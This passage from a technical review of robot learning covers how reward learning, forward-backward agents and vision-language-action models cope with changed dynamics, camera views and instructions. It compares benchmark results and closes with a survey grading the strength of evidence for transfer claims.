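The function $h$ can absorb the potential, leaving the reward in $g$, which depends only on the current state. For a new environment, one keeps $g$, discards $h$ and trains a new policy. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected. The later method *f-IRL* (2020) also recovers a state-only reward up to a constant.

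In one test, the expert passed a wall in a maze on the left, and the agent had to pass it on the right in a new maze. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to move forward after the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. Training on AIRL's reward gave a return of 130, compared with −59 for a policy that had imitated the expert on the intact robot. This was still well below the 316 from training on the true reward. Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 892 with the restriction and 1,840 without it.

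The condition on how states are connected is needed because even a state-only reward can be ambiguous. For example, suppose an agent on a chessboard must move one square up, down or sideways at every step, so it alternates between black and white. In episodes of fixed length, a bonus for white squares adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given start, so no demonstration can show whether the reward includes it. If the new environment lets the agent stand still, the bonus matters because the agent can earn it at every step by waiting on a white square. Demonstrations from an environment that allows waiting would have resolved the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites two earlier studies in which combining an expert's behaviour from several tasks similarly reduced ambiguity.

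## What happens when several things change at once?

The robot that walked into the dead end had a learned reward that was correct only under the old dynamics. Many remedies for one kind of change also depend on something else staying fixed, which is hard to guarantee outside the laboratory. Gao and colleagues point out in their survey of physical AI that a robot's task, surroundings and body can change together, which makes it hard to tell what the robot must adapt. For example, if a robot reaches for a cup and its gripper closes on nothing, it may have misjudged the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grasp or moved too late.

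### The colour of the puck

Suppose a robot arm must push every puck to the left-hand one of two spots, and half the pucks are red and half blue. Colour affects neither the reward nor the dynamics, so it is a distractor. Two images that differ only in the puck's colour have a bisimulation distance of 0, so an encoder trained for this task can discard the colour.

Now the user wants red pucks on the left and blue ones on the right. The old encoder gives the policy the same input for both colours, so the policy is right half the time. Retraining the policy can't help, because its input doesn't include the colour. VIBES (Freed et al.) acknowledges this limitation and contrasts its method with DreamerV4, a world model that is pretrained on video without any particular task but needs to be much larger and requires far more data. Training with random hues also leaves the policy unable to tell the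 colours apart.

Suppose instead that the encoder keeps the colour and the agent has learned successor features for two policies, one that pushes left and one that pushes right. Its four features record whether a red or a blue puck ends up on the left or the right spot. The new task then changes only the weights, to 1 for red-left and blue-right and 0 for the others, so the agent can sort pucks immediately.

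Then someone polishes the table. A hard push used to put the puck on its spot 90% of the time, but now it usually overshoots and succeeds 20% of the time. A gentle push now succeeds 80% of the time, up from 60%. The stored features are out of date, as they were for the fruit-picking agent in the wind. They still predict 0.9 for the hard push and 0.6 for the gentle one, so the agent pushes hard and usually fails.

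Training on both surfaces removes that error but introduces another. If the agent can't tell which surface it is on, its features predict the average over the two, which is 0.55 for the hard push and 0.70 for the gentle one. It therefore always pushes gently and succeeds 70% of the time. An agent that could identify the surface would succeed 85% of the time.

A policy might identify the surface from camera images, but only if its encoder has not learned to ignore how tables look. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026) describes a real test of this kind, in which an arm pushes a box along a track. In one condition, a visible cloth under half the track changes the friction. In the other, a hidden weight shifts the box's centre of mass, which only the box's motion can reveal. Training with random table textures prepares a policy for repainted tables, but it could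 also teach the policy to disregard the cloth.

### Agents for any reward, under new physics

Forward-backward (FB) agents, which can be given any reward after pretraining, have the same problem as the arm on two surfaces. Jeen trained them on recordings of three simulated robots (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped) with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, then tested them at 1.0 and 2.0 times normal. The observations did not include these values. Jeen compared the agents with an FB agent trained under the test physics.

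At 1.0 times, ordinary FB matched the reference on two of the three robots. At 2.0 times, it fell short on all three. Jeen then added a recurrent network that summarises the last 32 steps. This version roughly matched or beat every rival in all six tests. Its advantage was largest at 2.0 times on Cheetah and Quadruped, where it slightly beat the reference. Jeen suspects the reference had poor data there, because the exploring agent that collected it struggled to move the heavier robots into varied states.

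The form of the memory affected FB's score. A common shortcut, giving FB its last four observations and actions as one long input, lowered the score in five of the six tests.

Ordinary FB may have worked at normal mass because a compromise between the behaviours for light and heavy robots suits a robot in between. Compromises work badly if two environments require opposite actions. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) studies such cases, including mazes whose walls and doors move. If the open door is on the left in half the training mazes and on the right in the others, FB's predictions for a given position average over both. The resulting policy can be wrong in every maze, including those it trained on.

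Their remedy, Belief-FB, trains a transformer to summarise a set of transitions as a vector $h$ by predicting next states. The transformer receives neither the rewards nor the order of the transitions, so it has to concentrate on the dynamics. The forward network then receives $h$ together with the task vector $z$:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds') \approx F(s,a,[h;z])^\top B(s')\,\rho(ds')$$

The backward network $B$ stays the same for all environments, because giving it $h$ made the results worse. A second version, Rotation-FB, also draws the training task vectors near $h$, rather than uniformly from all directions as ordinary FB does. Different environments then use different parts of the space, so their policies interfere less.

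The table shows scores in training environments and in new ones. The new friction values (0.1 to 0.3) were all below the training range (0.4 to 1.0). One agent received a label for each training environment instead of an estimate.

| Method | Mazes: training / new | Wind direction: training / new | Friction: training / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| FB with environment label | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
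| Belief-FB | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

The label gave the best training scores but the worst scores in new environments because, unlike the inferred vector, it doesn't describe how one environment resembles another. For a simulated four-legged robot in wind, the vectors lay almost on a circle, and their positions on it matched the wind's direction, even for directions missing from training.

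These results also qualify the advice to train under varied dynamics. Bobrin and colleagues prove an error bound for FB in which one term can only grow as training includes more environments, since the same networks must fit them all. More environments also bring more data, so the bound doesn't settle whether variety helps overall. In practice, Belief-FB improved quickly up to about 25 training environments and then levelled off, while the rival methods stayed close to random behaviour.

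Belief-FB isn't strictly zero-shot, because before its test it receives a trajectory, without rewards, that a random policy has collected in the new environment. Trajectories shorter than a full 100-step episode gave poor results. Bobrin and colleagues warn that random exploration could fail in more complex environments, and a robot that falls over at once would learn little from it.

The scores of BFM-Zero, an FB agent for a real humanoid, changed by less than 7% when Li and colleagues moved it from its training simulator to a different one. But when they made a larger change, fixing 4 kg to the real robot's torso, it hit something within five seconds of trying to stand on one leg. They then searched for a better task vector, with an added reward for keeping the right foot raised, and the robot balanced for over 15 seconds. The network's weights had not changed, so it already contained a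 suitable behaviour. The vector computed from the requested pose just didn't produce it. In an FB agent, the task vector may therefore have to compensate for the physics as well as describe the goal.

### Robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot commands. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate human-controlled robots. Some then add reinforcement learning. A household robot controlled by a VLA could encounter an unfamiliar kitchen, a slippery cup and a new request at the same time.

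The training stages can interfere with one another. He and Xu describe evidence that training on robot actions overwrites what the model had learned about images and language, until it can't describe the scene it is working in. A method called Knowledge Insulation prevents action training from updating the pretrained part of the network and continues to train that part on images and text. In a controlled comparison, a model trained this way learned faster and generalised better.

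On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the best models succeed in more than 95% of attempts under standard conditions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including some weaker ones, under seven kinds of change. The table shows three of those models and MCF-Proto, a model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) that expresses movements relative to a frame it infers from its observations. Figures are success rates in per cent.

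| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.1 | 97.5 | not listed |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 69.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 | 36.7 | 66.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 87.9 | 98.3 |
| Background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 79.4 | 76.7 | 73.8 | 84.0 |
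| Object layout | 70.4 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 82.1 |

New camera viewpoints and starting poses reduced performance the most. MCF-Proto did much better on both, although its results come from a different study and its design may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Some choices helped with one change but hurt with another. OpenVLA-OFT normally has a second camera on the robot's wrist. Without it, success fell from 59.7% to 16.8% under new viewpoints of the main camera, but rose from 37.2% to 43.7% from new starting poses. Training a single version on all four LIBERO task suites raised success under new lighting from 85.8% to 91.6%, but lowered it with new backgrounds from 92.4% to 83.6%.

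The good scores with reworded instructions are misleading. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite of tasks with different objects. When they changed the goal, for instance by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot still tended to carry out the original task. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin failed in a similar way. If a training scene always comes with the same request, the robot can succeed in training by repeating what worked in that scene, without following the instruction.

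*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer test, varies the severity of each change. A version of NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 63%, 46% and 29% of attempts as the camera moved further from its usual place, and in 59.5%, 33.5% and 16.5% as noise in the measured pose of the gripper increased. Paraphrased instructions again made almost no difference. With added distractor objects, success rose from 72% at the mildest level to 81.5% at the most severe, so a higher level doesn't always mean a harder test.

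### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

A policy trained only to imitate successful demonstrations sees few mistakes and may not learn to recover from them. Suppose it makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps in a 100-step task. If it never recovers, it loses about five steps per episode on average. If it always recovers after one step, it loses 0.1. Doubling the task length roughly quadruples the loss without recovery but only doubles the loss with recovery. Reinforcement learning lets the policy practise from the states its own mistakes lead to.

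Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared the two ways of fine-tuning OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, to pick up an object and place it on a receptacle. Training in simulation varied the table, the object and the positions. The tests then introduced conditions outside the training set:

| Type of change | Examples | Reinforcement learning compared with imitation |
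|---|---|---|
| Execution | new starting poses and positions, object moved during the attempt | much better |
| Semantics | new objects, receptacles and wordings | moderately better |
| Vision | new tables, textures and image noise | about the same |

This pattern fits the explanation above, because practice teaches a policy to correct a bad approach or follow an object that has moved, but doesn't show it any new kinds of table. PPO did better than GRPO and DPO, two learning algorithms popular for language models, and converged in about 42 hours on one graphics processor.

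Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this benefit. RIPT-VLA, which learns from a reward for success or failure, scored within three points of OpenVLA-OFT on every test in *LIBERO-Plus*, including new starting poses. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by taking another model, π0.5, after imitation and training it further with PPO on the same instructions and scenes. On tests with swapped objects or new tasks, the extra training changed its success rate by no more than four points, leaving it between 16% and 55%. Changing the imitation data beforehand helped far more in some cases. Liu and colleagues had varied the conditions during training, which may be why their policies learned something more general than how to succeed in a few fixed scenes.

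There is also some evidence from real robots. He and Xu cite a report by the company Physical Intelligence on π*0.6, which learns from its own attempts and from human corrections. On its hardest tasks, learning this way roughly doubled the work done in a given time and halved the failure rate. These figures don't show which kinds of change the robot handles better.

The results of *LIBERO-Plus* and the comparison by Liu and colleagues concern images, instructions and starting states, because neither study changed the mass or friction of anything. A policy that did well in these tests could still fail with a heavier cup.

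### Measuring a combination

Most of these tests change one thing at a time. To measure how two changes interact, Fei and colleagues take an equal number of attempts with neither change, with each one alone and with both. Among the successful attempts, let $q_i$ be the share with change $i$, $q_j$ the share with change $j$, and $q_{ij}$ the share with both. Their measure is the covariance of the two changes:

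$$\Delta_{ij} = q_{ij} - q_i\,q_j$$

Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time normally, 60% with a new camera angle and 50% with a new starting pose. If each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present, the robot succeeds 33% of the time with both (0.6 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.33), and the measure is zero. If it succeeds only 20% of the time with both, the measure is about −0.025, and the combination is harder than the separate tests suggest.

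Visual changes in the simulated houses only sometimes combined in this harmful way. For manipulation, He and Xu cite THE COLOSSEUM, a benchmark that varies both visual and physical factors, on which performance fell sharply when changes occurred together.

### How strong is the evidence?

In their November 2026 survey, He and Xu graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 papers on robot learning. In 145, the compared conditions differed only in what was transferred and allowed the same amount of practice on the target task, so the comparison can show that the transferred data, policy or simulator caused the improvement. In 36 others, something else also differed, such as the size of the model. Three relied on outside results or systems that weren't comparable, and one had no comparison.

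Only 15 of the 185 also reported both the number of trials or training runs and a measure of how much the results varied. Without these, a reader often can't tell a real difference from luck. If one policy succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts and another in 10 of 20, the difference is 20 percentage points, but a rough 95% interval runs from −10 to 50. The tests of FB agents by Jeen and by Bobrin and colleagues each used five training runs and reported the variation. The main results table of *LIBERO-Plus* gives a single success rate for each model and change, so the gaps of a few points between OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA are weak evidence that either model is better.

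The comparisons isolated what was transferred in 36 of 38 claims about transfer to new tasks, 34 of 43 about transfer from simulation to reality, and 30 of 45 about transfer of knowledge from the web. The claims about web knowledge cover many of the large instruction-following models, which are expensive to retrain with only one thing changed. The developers of several prominent humanoid systems from 2025 and 2026 have published only model cards, which makes their claims especially hard to check.

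These counts don't describe the whole field, because He and Xu chose the papers for their relevance. One person did the main grading, and unclear cases received the lower grade. The grades also don't measure realism, so a careful simulation can score higher than a less complete experiment on a real robot, even if the robot experiment is more useful to an engineer.

Of the 185 claims, He and Xu found none that had been independently replicated. They counted a replication only if a group with no author in common reran the same comparison under closely similar conditions, so a success with the same method on another robot didn't qualify. Repeating physical experiments takes equipment and many hours of supervision. Two recent systems may make this easier. RoboArena spreads trials of the same policies across several institutions, and AutoEval resets the scene and scores each attempt automatically.
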